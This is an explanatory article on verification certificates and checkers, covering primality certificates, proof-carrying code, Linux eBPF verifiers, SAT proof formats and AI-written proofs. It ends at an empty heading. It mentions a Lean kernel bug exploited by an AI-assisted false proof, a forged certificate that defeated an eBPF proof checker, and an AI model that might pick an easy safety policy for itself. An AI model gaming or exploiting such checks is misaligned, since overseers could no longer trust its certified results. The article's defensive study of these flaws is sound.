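# Correctness and checkable certificates of correctness in AI verification

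## Having a property and being able to prove it to someone else

In computer science, verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or neural network behaves as it should. A flight-control program may never divide by zero, and an image classifier may give the same label under every small change to a picture, even if nobody, including their makers, can prove it. *Object-level correctness* means that a system has a desired property, whether or not anyone can prove it.

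Most people who rely on a system did not build it, and may have good reason not to take the builder's word that it has a given property. A *certificate* is data offered as evidence that the property holds, which they can check without trusting its producer. The program or procedure that accepts or rejects the certificate is the *checker*. Someone must first write the property down as a precise, formal statement, called the *specification*. This is easy for "never divides by zero" and very hard for "drives safely". A *verifier* is a tool that searches for a proof of the specification or for a counterexample to it. Some verifiers output a certificate along with their verdict, but others output only the verdict, so outsiders have to trust the tool.

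A bug led Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher to certificates. From 1991, their software library LEDA included a program that decided whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) recounts that in 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, together with such a drawing. Finding the fault took days. The program already provided a drawing with each "yes"; after that, it also had to support each "no" by identifying one of two forbidden patterns in the graph. A hard theorem from 1930 shows that every graph that cannot be drawn without crossings contains such a pattern, but the user needs only the easy converse, that a graph containing one cannot be drawn without crossings.

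A checker or verifier is *sound* if every claim it accepts is true. A method is *complete* if it can establish every true claim of the kind it handles. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound.

### Certificates for 91 and 97

Prime numbers are a convenient example because nobody disputes the specification. To show that 91 is composite, one can name the factors 7 and 13, and the checker multiplies them. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, recalls that Frank Cole did the same for 2^67 − 1, whose factors had taken him "three years of Sundays" to find. At a meeting in 1903, he silently worked out 2^67 − 1 and then 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, and the two results agreed.

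Proving that 97 is prime means showing that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, so there is nothing obvious to exhibit. A list of failed divisions would work for 97, but no computer could store the list for a prime of several hundred digits. Pratt's certificate uses powers instead. For 97 it contains the base 5, and the checker computes powers of 5 modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97 at each step. Repeated squaring gives 5^2 = 25, 5^4 = 43, 5^8 = 6, 5^16 = 36 and 5^32 = 35. Multiplying the last two gives 5^48 = 96, and squaring that gives 5^96 = 1.

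Seven multiplications are enough to prove that 97 is prime because they determine k, the smallest positive exponent for which 5^k = 1. Since 5^96 = 1, k divides 96. The prime factors of 96 are 2 and 3, so any divisor smaller than 96 also divides 96/2 = 48 or 96/3 = 32. If k were such a divisor, 5^48 or 5^32 would equal 1, but they equal 96 and 35. So k is 96, and the powers of 5 give 96 different remainders, which are all the numbers from 1 to 96. Each of these numbers can be multiplied by a further power of 5 to give 1, which would be impossible if it shared a factor greater than 1 with 97. Hence 97 has no factor between 1 and itself.

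The argument relied on 2 and 3 being prime, so the certificate must contain smaller certificates for them. The certificate for 3 uses base 2. Modulo 3, 2^2 = 1 but 2^1 = 2, and 2 is the only prime factor of 3 − 1. The checker accepts 2 without further proof because 2 − 1 = 1 has no prime factors.

A checker that skipped these smaller certificates would be unsound, because it could accept a false certificate that 91 is prime. Modulo 91, 3^6 = 1, so 3^90 = 1 as well. If someone claimed that 90 was prime, the checker would run only one further test, that 3^(90/90) = 3 differs from 1, and 91 would pass. With the true prime factors of 90, which are 2, 3 and 5, 91 fails because 3^(90/3) = 3^30 = 1.

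Pratt proved the system sound and complete, meaning that every number with a certificate is prime and every prime has a certificate. He also proved that a prime p needs a certificate of at most 4 log2 p lines. For 97 the bound is 26 lines, and the certificate above takes 13 in his notation. A prime of 300 digits needs fewer than 4,000. Many other questions have no certificates known to stay this short, a difficulty that arises with solver proofs. Wimmer and Noschinski (2025), in *A Formalization of Pratt's Primality Certificates*, redid the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing machine-checkable mathematical proofs. They also produced a *verified checker*, which is an executable checker with its own proof of soundness.

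### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Writing a certificate that a large number p is prime requires factoring p − 1, which may be very hard, and then searching for a base that works. The checker only has to multiply to test the one candidate in the certificate, without searching through a huge number of others.

A recent case from mathematics has the same shape. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

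- (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The conjecture had stood for decades, yet a patient student can confirm in an afternoon that it is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed this in Isabelle/HOL in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated one day after the counterexample was announced.

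Nobody has proved that finding an answer must be harder than checking one. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a machine can check quickly, and P is the class of those that a machine can answer quickly without a certificate. Whether the two classes are the same is still an open question. Pratt knew of no efficient way to recognise primes, but Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found one in 2002, which showed that primality is in P.

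### Four combinations of fact and certificate

Since the property and the certificate can come apart, there are four cases.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **A checker has accepted a certificate** | A counterexample found with an AI model, which anyone can recompute | A false theorem, written with AI help, that gets past a faulty proof checker |
| **No accepted certificate** | A robust image classifier on which every verifier runs out of time | A fragile image classifier that no verifier has managed to prove robust |

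Neural networks are usually in the bottom row. In VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for neural network verifiers, each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero if it runs out of time. When every tool times out, nobody can tell whether the network is robust or has a weakness that no one found. The organisers generally do not know the answer beforehand either, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A weakness can, however, be proved with an input that breaks the specification. That input is a certificate that the network does not satisfy the specification, and the organisers check it by running the network on it.

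The dangerous case is when a checker accepts a certificate for a false claim, because the result looks exactly like success. This can happen in at least three ways.

The checker may be unsound. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people and AI models write proofs for a machine to check, and its *kernel* is the small part that decides whether to accept them. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple repeated calculation on whole numbers. According to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a kernel bug, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False. The smaller proof showed that the kernel was unsound, because no sound system can prove False, whereas the Collatz conjecture might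 really be false. The release notes of Lean (2026) confirm that the kernel could be made to accept "any other theorem" in the same way.

A checker can work correctly and still check the wrong specification. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a counterexample to miss the stated constraints by a small tolerance, to account for rounding errors. This loosened the specification, so one tool could prove that no input violates the original while another submitted an input that violated only the loosened version, and both could count as correct. For 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001 is still not penalised, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claims a proof.

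The fault may also lie in software that the checker runs on or relies on. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof. The security firm traced this to a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, and stressed that the kernel's logic was not at fault. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so only the certificate was worthless here, but the same fault could presumably have been used to get a false theorem approved.

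The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for an accepted certificate to guarantee its claim. John Rushby introduced the idea in 1981 for computer security, where the aim was to make the safety of a whole system depend on a small part of it. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) applies the idea to proofs and cites Kumar's division of the base into formal models of components, components without a formal model (such as an operating system), and the tools that check the proofs. A second checker that verifies the first also has to be trusted, so adding one enlarges the base.

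### Proving the producer or checking each output

One way to gain confidence in a program's answers is to prove once that the program is correct for every input. The alternative is to check each answer as the program produces it.

A matching in a graph is a set of lines of which no two share an endpoint, and one program in LEDA finds a largest possible matching. The program has 330 lines of code, and after a brief attempt to verify it, Mehlhorn's group estimated that the work would take several man-years. The checker for its output fits on half a page. In the simplest case, the certificate is a set of points chosen so that every line in the graph touches at least one of them. Since no two lines in a matching share an endpoint, a matching cannot have more lines than the certificate has points. A matching with exactly that many lines is therefore as large as possible.

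Even so, the published checker was wrong. Alkassar and colleagues point out that it never tested whether the proposed matching was a matching. If two points are joined by one line, and the input marks both points and lists the line twice, the checker counts two marked points and two lines. It then accepts a "matching" of size two, although the largest has size one. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) adds that the checker also did not test whether the listed lines belonged to the graph. The group discovered this second omission only when it tried to verify the checker. It then verified a version that had been translated by hand from the original C++. By 2019 Abdulaziz had also largely finished a proof of the matching algorithm itself, a task the group had found too daunting about a decade earlier.

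A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, calls a compiler verified if it comes with a formal proof that, for every source program S, it either reports an error or produces code C that behaves as S does. Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, meets this definition. One could instead keep an unproved compiler and pass each pair S and C to a validator, which accepts only if it can establish that the two behave alike. If the validator is proved sound, the compiler and validator together also meet Leroy's definition, and any code the validator accepts has an equally strong guarantee.

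A proof that the producer is correct covers all its outputs, but it has to be redone when the producer changes. It also still leaves a trusted computing base. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists, among the things a CompCert user must still trust, the formal definition of the source language and some unproved code at both ends of the compiler. Checking each output works with any producer, but checking one output gives no assurance about the next, and an answer may fail the check just when somebody needs it. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model writes only valid proofs, and developers replace the models every few months, so checking each output is the only strategy available for AI-written mathematics.

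### Rice's theorem

Leroy remarks that a validator must sometimes reject correct code, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. More generally, by Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program computes and holds for some programs but not others.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the short proof. Suppose such an algorithm existed for some property, and that a program q has the property while a program that never answers lacks it. To find out whether a machine M ever halts on an input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then, if that run ends, does whatever q does. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on w. The algorithm would therefore solve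 the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

So no universal verifier can always answer and always be right. Certificates are limited too. Suppose a sound checker accepted some certificate for every program that has the property, and some certificate of the opposite for every program that lacks it. We could then decide the property by trying every possible string until the checker accepted one. Rice's theorem rules this out, so some programs have no certificate of either kind.

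The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program, or of every program written in a restricted form. It also does not apply to an image classifier with a fixed number of pixels and finite-precision arithmetic, which has finitely many inputs and always finishes; the obstacle there is the amount of computation needed to cover them all. Researchers dispute how far the theorem bears on the alignment of AI systems, meaning whether they act as people intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply it to arbitrary AI models and conclude that alignment is undecidable, while Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that it cannot in general settle whether such traits are decidable. This disagreement matters less than the titles suggest, because Melo and colleagues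 also hold that designers can assemble provably aligned systems from operations already proved aligned. Similarly, someone who has to run programs written by strangers can refuse any that arrive without a proof, although this means rejecting some harmless ones.

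## Proof-carrying code: programs shipped with a safety proof

An operating system sometimes has to run untrusted code where it could do great harm. A packet filter, for example, is a short routine that inspects every message arriving from the network and selects those an application wants. It runs fastest inside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory and hardware (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), but a faulty or hostile filter there could overwrite anything on the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that such code should arrive with a formal proof that it is safe. In this scheme, called *proof-carrying code*, the proof is the certificate, and the receiving machine, or host, checks it before running the program.

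### How the scheme works

The host's designers first publish a safety policy. It contains a precondition, which describes the state of the machine when the host calls the program, including the addresses the program may use. It also contains a *condition generator*, a procedure that reads machine code and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy. Finally, the policy lists the rules of logic and arithmetic a proof may use.

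The producer runs the generator on the program, finds a proof of the resulting formula and sends the proof with the machine code. The host runs the generator again on the code it received, so it does not depend on the producer for the formula, and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula. If it does, the host runs the code directly on the processor, with no further checks.

Necula and Lee defined safety using an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha processor that tests every address before reading or writing and gets stuck if the policy forbids the access. A program is safe if it never gets stuck on this machine. Once someone has proved that every test succeeds, the program runs the same way on the real processor, which doesn't perform the tests.

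### A seven-line example

Suppose the host keeps a table with an entry for each running process. Each entry consists of a tag and, 8 bytes after it, a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the host calls the process's code, register r0 holds the address of the tag. The precondition is therefore that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable addresses, and that r0 + 8 is also writable if the word stored at r0 is not zero.

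Necula and Lee's program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. The right-hand column shows what the generator requires at each line and is easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Line | Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set r1 to r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 is readable; r0 + 8 − 8 is readable; if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0, r0 + 8 is writable |
| 2 | Load r0 from address r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 is readable, plus everything line 3 needs |
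| 3 | Load r2 from address r1 − 8 | r1 − 8 is readable; if the word at r1 − 8 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 4 | Add 1 to r0 | If r2 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 5 | If r2 is 0, jump to line 7 | If r2 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 6 | Store r0 at address r1 | r1 is writable |
| 7 | Return | Nothing |

The store on line 6 needs a writable address in r1. Line 5 skips the store when r2 is 0, so the requirement applies only when r2 is not 0. Line 3 fills r2 from memory, so the generator replaces "r2" with "the word at r1 − 8" and adds the requirement that this address be readable. Line 1 sets r1, so the generator replaces r1 with r0 + 8 throughout. The formula to prove is that the precondition implies everything in the first row, whatever the registers and memory contain.

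The proof mainly has to show that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Each requirement then matches a clause of the precondition. Register arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, so the rule that allows this cancellation applies only when r0's value is between 0 and 2^64 − 1, and the precondition must guarantee that it is.

Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in LF, a formal language in which a proof's type is the statement it proves. Checking a proof therefore means type-checking it, and the type checker was about five pages of C code. For this example, the code and proof together took up 340 bytes, and the host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

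### Tampering

An attacker who intercepts the program might delete line 5, so that the program writes to the data word regardless of the tag. The generator would then require r0 + 8 to be writable unconditionally. The precondition does not imply this, and the enclosed proof proves a different formula, so the host rejects the program. If the attacker alters the proof instead, it becomes either invalid or a proof of the wrong formula.

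If the attacker changes "add 1" to "add 2" on line 4, however, the formula stays the same, because no address depends on the data. The host accepts the altered program, which computes the wrong number but is as safe for the rest of memory as the original. The attacker could also replace both the code and the proof, but if the new pair passes the check, the new code obeys the policy too. Tampered code therefore either fails the check or is safe, though only in the sense the policy defines. A digital signature identifies who supplied a program but doesn't show that the program is safe.

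### The packet-filter experiments

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters in assembly language. Under the policy, a filter could read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, but write only to the scratch memory. It could jump only forward, which guarantees that it finishes. Their theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", sometimes needed a programmer to add a new fact about arithmetic. Otherwise it produced each proof in five to ten seconds.

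| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They then replayed 200,000 packets recorded at Carnegie Mellon University and compared the proof-carrying filters with three other ways of running untrusted code safely. The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than the BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, which interprets each filter and checks every memory access as it runs. They were about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts extra instructions to confine each memory access. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, whose compiler adds its own checks.

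The proof-carrying filters processed packets faster than the alternatives, but their proofs had to be checked first. The TCP filter made up the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second at the time, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute.

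The 25% is probably the fairest measure of the overhead of run-time checks, because Necula and Lee added the fault-isolation checks to the same hand-tuned assembly code, whereas the Modula-3 figures also depend on the quality of a compiler. However, the fault-isolation checks had less to enforce, since filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block around each packet.

None of the four filters contained a loop. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction checksum routine that did, and they had to write its *loop invariant* by hand. A loop invariant is a statement that holds each time the program goes round the loop, and the generator cannot reduce the loop to a finite formula without it. The host checked the resulting proof in 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version.

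### What the host must still trust

The host needs a correct checker and a correct policy, but it does not need to trust the producer, the compiler or the theorem prover. The policy can be complicated. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* applies the scheme to assembly routines that work on data from Standard ML programs, and the policy includes typing rules that describe how the compiler arranges data in memory. Under one rule, a program may read two consecutive words at an address that has the type "pair". If such a rule were wrong, a producer could give a valid proof that a dangerous program is safe.

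Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) listed four places where a bug could defeat the guarantee: the condition generator, the logical axioms, the typing rules and the checker. The generator in one commercial system had 23,000 lines of C. A bug there would make both the code's producer and its consumer work with the wrong formula, and the checker would correctly accept a proof of that formula. Designers had proved typing rules sound on paper, but some proofs covered only simplified versions of the rules, and no machine had checked any of them.

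Appel's *foundational* version removes the generator and the typing rules from the trusted computing base by moving their work into the proof. It describes the processor in higher-order logic, a general language for mathematics. It defines each instruction as a relation between the registers and memory before and after the instruction runs. For a load instruction, the relation also requires the policy to permit the address, so a forbidden load has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. This definition applies directly to the numbers that make up the machine code, so the host doesn't need a generator to produce a formula.

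The producer now has to prove from the definition what the generator used to assume. The producer also has to prove the typing rules. A type is defined as a set of values, and each typing rule is a theorem about such sets, whose proof the host checks. So a producer can use a type system that the host's designers have never seen.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, then tried to find out how small the trusted part could be. Their trusted part had 2,668 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java and between 50,000 and 200,000 for ordinary Java virtual machines. The C program that checks proofs and loads code took up 803 of those lines. The other 1,865 were the specification, and 1,465 of these described the instructions of the Sparc processor. More than half of what a user had to trust was a description of the hardware, and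 an error in it would lead the checker to accept proofs of the wrong theorem.

The C program used no library functions and compiled to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough that someone who suspected the C compiler of inserting a back door could compare them with the source by hand. Appel and colleagues also cite an estimate that early Java-enabled browsers had one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate their system would contain about one such bug, although lines of logic and lines of browser code are hardly comparable.

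The small checker needed large proofs. The test case, a library of lemmas for later use in proofs about programs, had 4.2 million nodes and took 9.4 seconds to type-check on a 1 GHz computer. It did not yet prove any particular program safe.

### Linux's verifier

Linux lets users run programs inside its kernel, for instance to filter packets or monitor the system, without supplying a safety proof. The programs are written in eBPF, a small instruction set. When someone loads a program, a verifier built into Linux follows the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values that each register may hold. Linux rejects the program if the verifier cannot rule out a forbidden access. The verifier outputs no certificate, so the whole verifier belongs to the trusted computing base.

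*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) reports that the eBPF verifier had grown to about 10,000 lines by 2021, and describes two kinds of failure. Soundness bugs let unsafe programs through, and the paper counts ten entries for such bugs in the public register of security flaws for 2021. False rejections keep safe programs out, and developers respond by switching off compiler optimisations or rewriting their source code until the verifier accepts the result. Making the verifier's analysis more sophisticated can reduce false rejections, but each addition can introduce new soundness bugs. Testing has traditionally concentrated on soundness bugs. *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues) compares the verifier's behaviour with a specification to find both kinds of failure.

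*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a false rejection. A program writes u bytes to the start of an 800-byte buffer, where u is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes directly after. The second write always ends at or before byte 800. But the verifier tracks the write's starting point and length separately, and each may be as large as 800, so it calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

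### Letting users supply the missing proof

Sun (2025) proposed letting users prove what the verifier cannot, in a set of patches titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. The patches implement the design in Sun and Su's paper *Prove It to the Kernel*. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it goes back over the relevant instructions and records exactly what they compute. It then writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and fails the safety check. For the buffer, the formula requires u to be between 0 and 800 and u + (800 − u) to be greater than 800.

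Linux pauses the analysis and passes the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where cvc5, an automatic solver for logical formulas, looks for a proof that the formula is contradictory. A checker inside Linux tests the proof, and the analysis continues if the proof is valid. The buffer proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The essential steps simplify u + (800 − u) to 800 and show that 800 is not greater than 800.

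With this addition, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. Sun stresses that the checker, with about 5,000 lines of code, has to be trusted, but the solver, with more than 500,000, does not. Starovoitov (2025), a maintainer of eBPF, replied that many of the rejected programs seemed to fail in similar ways, and asked which gaps the patches addressed beyond the three examples in the paper. If the gaps are few, extending the verifier might be simpler than adding a proof checker.

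Unlike Necula and Lee's design, this one requires a proof only when the Linux verifier is about to reject a program. Proofs can therefore reduce false rejections, but they don't prevent the verifier from accepting unsafe programs. The proof checker also adds to the code that Linux users must trust.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker while trying to formalise it. The checker accepted some proof steps without checking them and contained memory errors. Some of its rules were unsound, including one that holds for ordinary whole numbers but fails when machine arithmetic wraps around. They forged a certificate that the checker accepted for any formula, which an attacker could have used to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

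Their replacement, Keel, is a verified checker. They proved in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory, and that its C code makes no memory errors and runs in time proportional to the size of its input. On 1,588 files of real eBPF programs, Linux reached the same verdict with either checker, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast. Users must still trust the part of Linux that writes the formula; the formal descriptions of arithmetic, C and the kernel's functions; the program that prints Keel as C code; the C compiler; and Lean, which checked the proofs.

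### Why the original scheme did not spread

Necula and Lee had already named the automatic generation of proofs as one of the most serious obstacles. Loops were the hardest part, because someone had to supply the invariants. A producer could always make the proof easier by inserting run-time checks, but this lost some of the speed that justified the scheme. It probably also mattered that the alternatives were good enough. A host that could tolerate somewhat slower code could use fault isolation, which required no proof from producers.

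The size of proofs was another difficulty. In 2021 Nelson and colleagues presented ExoBPF, a prototype in which users would supply complete safety proofs written in Lean, and Linux would only check them. To avoid writing a full proof for every program, they wrote a verifier in Lean and proved it correct once. Each program then needed only a short proof that the verifier accepted it. In their example, the short proof was 8 kB and took 1.3 seconds to check, but the verifier's correctness proof was 28 MB and took 7.5 seconds. They suggested storing the correctness proof so that Linux would not have to check it each time. According to Cai and colleagues, the team disbanded the project because the proofs were too large.

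Someone also has to write the safety policy and keep it up to date. The policy for packet filters in 1996 needed only a few lines to describe the permitted memory. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes certificates that contain loop invariants and other facts about a program, which Linux would check using a small, fixed set of rules. An early prototype handles some eBPF programs, and checking seems to work particularly well for larger ones. But the policy would have to cover every instruction, every function that programs can call and every resource that Linux manages, and change whenever they do. Fink leaves open whether anyone can maintain such a policy.

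In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues ask programmers to annotate their source code instead. Their tools verify the code and compile it to annotated eBPF code, which a small checker then examines. This allows a wider range of programs, but programmers have to do more of the work.

### Proofs for AI-written code

AI systems can now write many of the proofs, which may remove the obstacle that Necula and Lee considered most serious. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, on top of a detailed hardware model that includes interrupts and power failures. They call reasoning at this level tedious but within the agents' abilities. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, by He, Li and colleagues, uses language models to automate the search for proofs about similar software. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust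 Code* describes using AI to prove properties of existing Linux code. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so users need not trust the AI. Where the company's tools cannot handle part of the code, its engineers write a substitute model and test that it matches the original.

These projects use AI to write proofs about software, but the software does not have to be written by an AI. Keel is closer to AI-written code with a proof attached. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the checker and its proofs, while Cai and colleagues directed the work and chose the design and the theorems. Lean checks every proof here too.

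A language model could take the place of the untrusted producer in Necula and Lee's scheme. Someone other than the model would still have to set the policy, because a model that chose its own could pick one that is easy to satisfy. A proof of memory safety does not establish that the code does what its users want, as the change from "add 1" to "add 2" showed. Keel is not proof-carrying code in Necula and Lee's sense, because Linux runs its C code without checking the Lean proof. Anyone who installs Keel must either check the proof separately or trust someone who has.

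## Solvers that must prove their negative answers

In Sun's patches for Linux, cvc5 has to prove that no values satisfy a formula. Engineers rely on similar negative answers when they ask a solver whether any input makes a circuit fail, or whether any attack on a network exists. The simplest setting for these questions is *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT. A SAT formula is a list of *clauses* built from variables that can be true or false. Each clause consists of *literals*, which are variables or negated variables, and is true if at least one of its literals is true. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true. With n variables, there are 2^n possible assignments.

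If a solver answers "satisfiable", the assignment it found is a certificate that a checker can verify in one pass through the clauses. A bare "unsatisfiable" gives a checker nothing to inspect, and the answer would look the same if a bug had made the solver skip part of the search. Neural network verifiers have the same asymmetry.

### A proof in two lines

A typical SAT solver tries values for some of the variables until it reaches a contradiction. It then derives a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible, adds it to the formula's clauses, and continues searching. A *clausal proof* records these learned clauses in order and ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. If each learned clause follows from the original clauses and those learned before it, the original formula is unsatisfiable.

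The checker can test a new clause by *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP. It sets every literal in the new clause to false. Whenever all but one of the literals in an earlier clause are false, it sets the last one to true, and it repeats this step as long as it can. If every literal in some earlier clause becomes false, no assignment can satisfy the earlier clauses and violate the new one, so the new clause follows from them.

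Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates this with four clauses that together rule out every assignment to two variables:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The proof adds two more. The hints tell the checker which clauses to use, and in what order.

| Line | New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | 1, 2 | Sets a to false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true. Both literals of clause 2 are now false, so the checker accepts the new clause. |
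| 6 | Empty | 5, 3, 4 | Has no literals to set. Clause 5 forces a to be true, and clause 3 then forces b to be true. Both literals of clause 4 are now false, so the checker accepts the empty clause, and the formula is unsatisfiable. |

In the LRAT format, with 1 for a and 2 for b, the whole proof is:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line contains the new clause's number, its literals, a zero, the hints and a final zero. The checker rejects a line if a hinted clause still has two or more literals that could be true, because such a clause doesn't force any of them to be true. It also rejects a line if it uses all the hints without reaching a contradiction. If clause 4 were missing, the checker would reject line 6 for this reason. That would be correct, because setting both variables to true would then satisfy the formula.

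A plain RUP proof lists only the new clauses, so the checker has to search for the clauses that force values. LRAT removes this search by including hints that identify those clauses, which makes the checker simpler and faster. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes the format and an extension of an existing checker, DRAT-trim, that adds the hints. Nobody has to trust the program that adds them, because a wrong hint can only make a line fail the check.

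### Steps that do not follow from the formula

Solvers also use steps that RUP cannot justify. Suppose a formula encodes the problem of dividing some numbers into two groups. Swapping the groups turns any solution into another, so a solver can put one chosen number in the first group and save half the work. The formula does not imply this choice, but if it has a solution, it has one with that number in the first group.

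The DRAT format, which solvers commonly produce, allows such steps through a more general test. A proof may add a clause C if C contains a literal x that passes a check against every existing clause D containing "not x". The checker combines C with the rest of D and uses RUP to confirm that the combined clause follows from the formula. Adding a clause that passes this test never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If an assignment satisfies the formula but not C, it makes x false, and changing x to true satisfies C. The change could only make a clause D false if D contains "not x". But the combined clause was true and C was false before the change, so D has another true literal and stays true.

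DRAT proofs can also delete clauses, which keeps the list short and speeds up the checker. Deleting a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so a valid proof that reaches the empty clause still shows that the original formula was unsatisfiable.

### The SAT Competition and certifying algorithms

The organisers of the annual SAT Competition could always test a claimed solution, but they could catch a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" only if another solver found a solution. A faulty solver could even benefit from its bug, because abandoning a search early made it look fast. In 2013 the competition introduced tracks that required proofs of unsatisfiability, and it later extended the requirement to its main track.

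Wrong negative answers still occur in solvers for richer kinds of formula. z3 is a widely used solver for formulas about numbers, sets and other data. Philipp asked it for a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements. The full set is a solution, but z3 answered "unsatisfiable". Another solver, clasp, reported that a solution was optimal when a better one existed.

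A solver that supplies proofs is a *certifying algorithm*, which returns a certificate with every answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer set out the general idea in a 2011 survey, drawing on their experience with LEDA, and call the certificate a witness. LEDA's certificates for matchings and graph drawings are at most slightly larger than the graph, whereas a SAT proof can be vastly larger than the formula.

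In 1989, Blum and Kannan proposed a way to check programs without certificates. Their checker runs the program on further inputs. Suppose a program answers that graph H is not graph G with its points relabelled. The checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result matches G. If the program's original answer was right, it should now answer "yes" whenever the checker picked G and "no" whenever it picked H. If H is in fact G relabelled, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program has only an even chance of giving the expected answer. The probability that a wrong answer goes undetected after 20 rounds is about one in a million. However, this method gives the user no proof to keep or pass on, and it depends on a special feature of the problem.

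### The 200-terabyte proof

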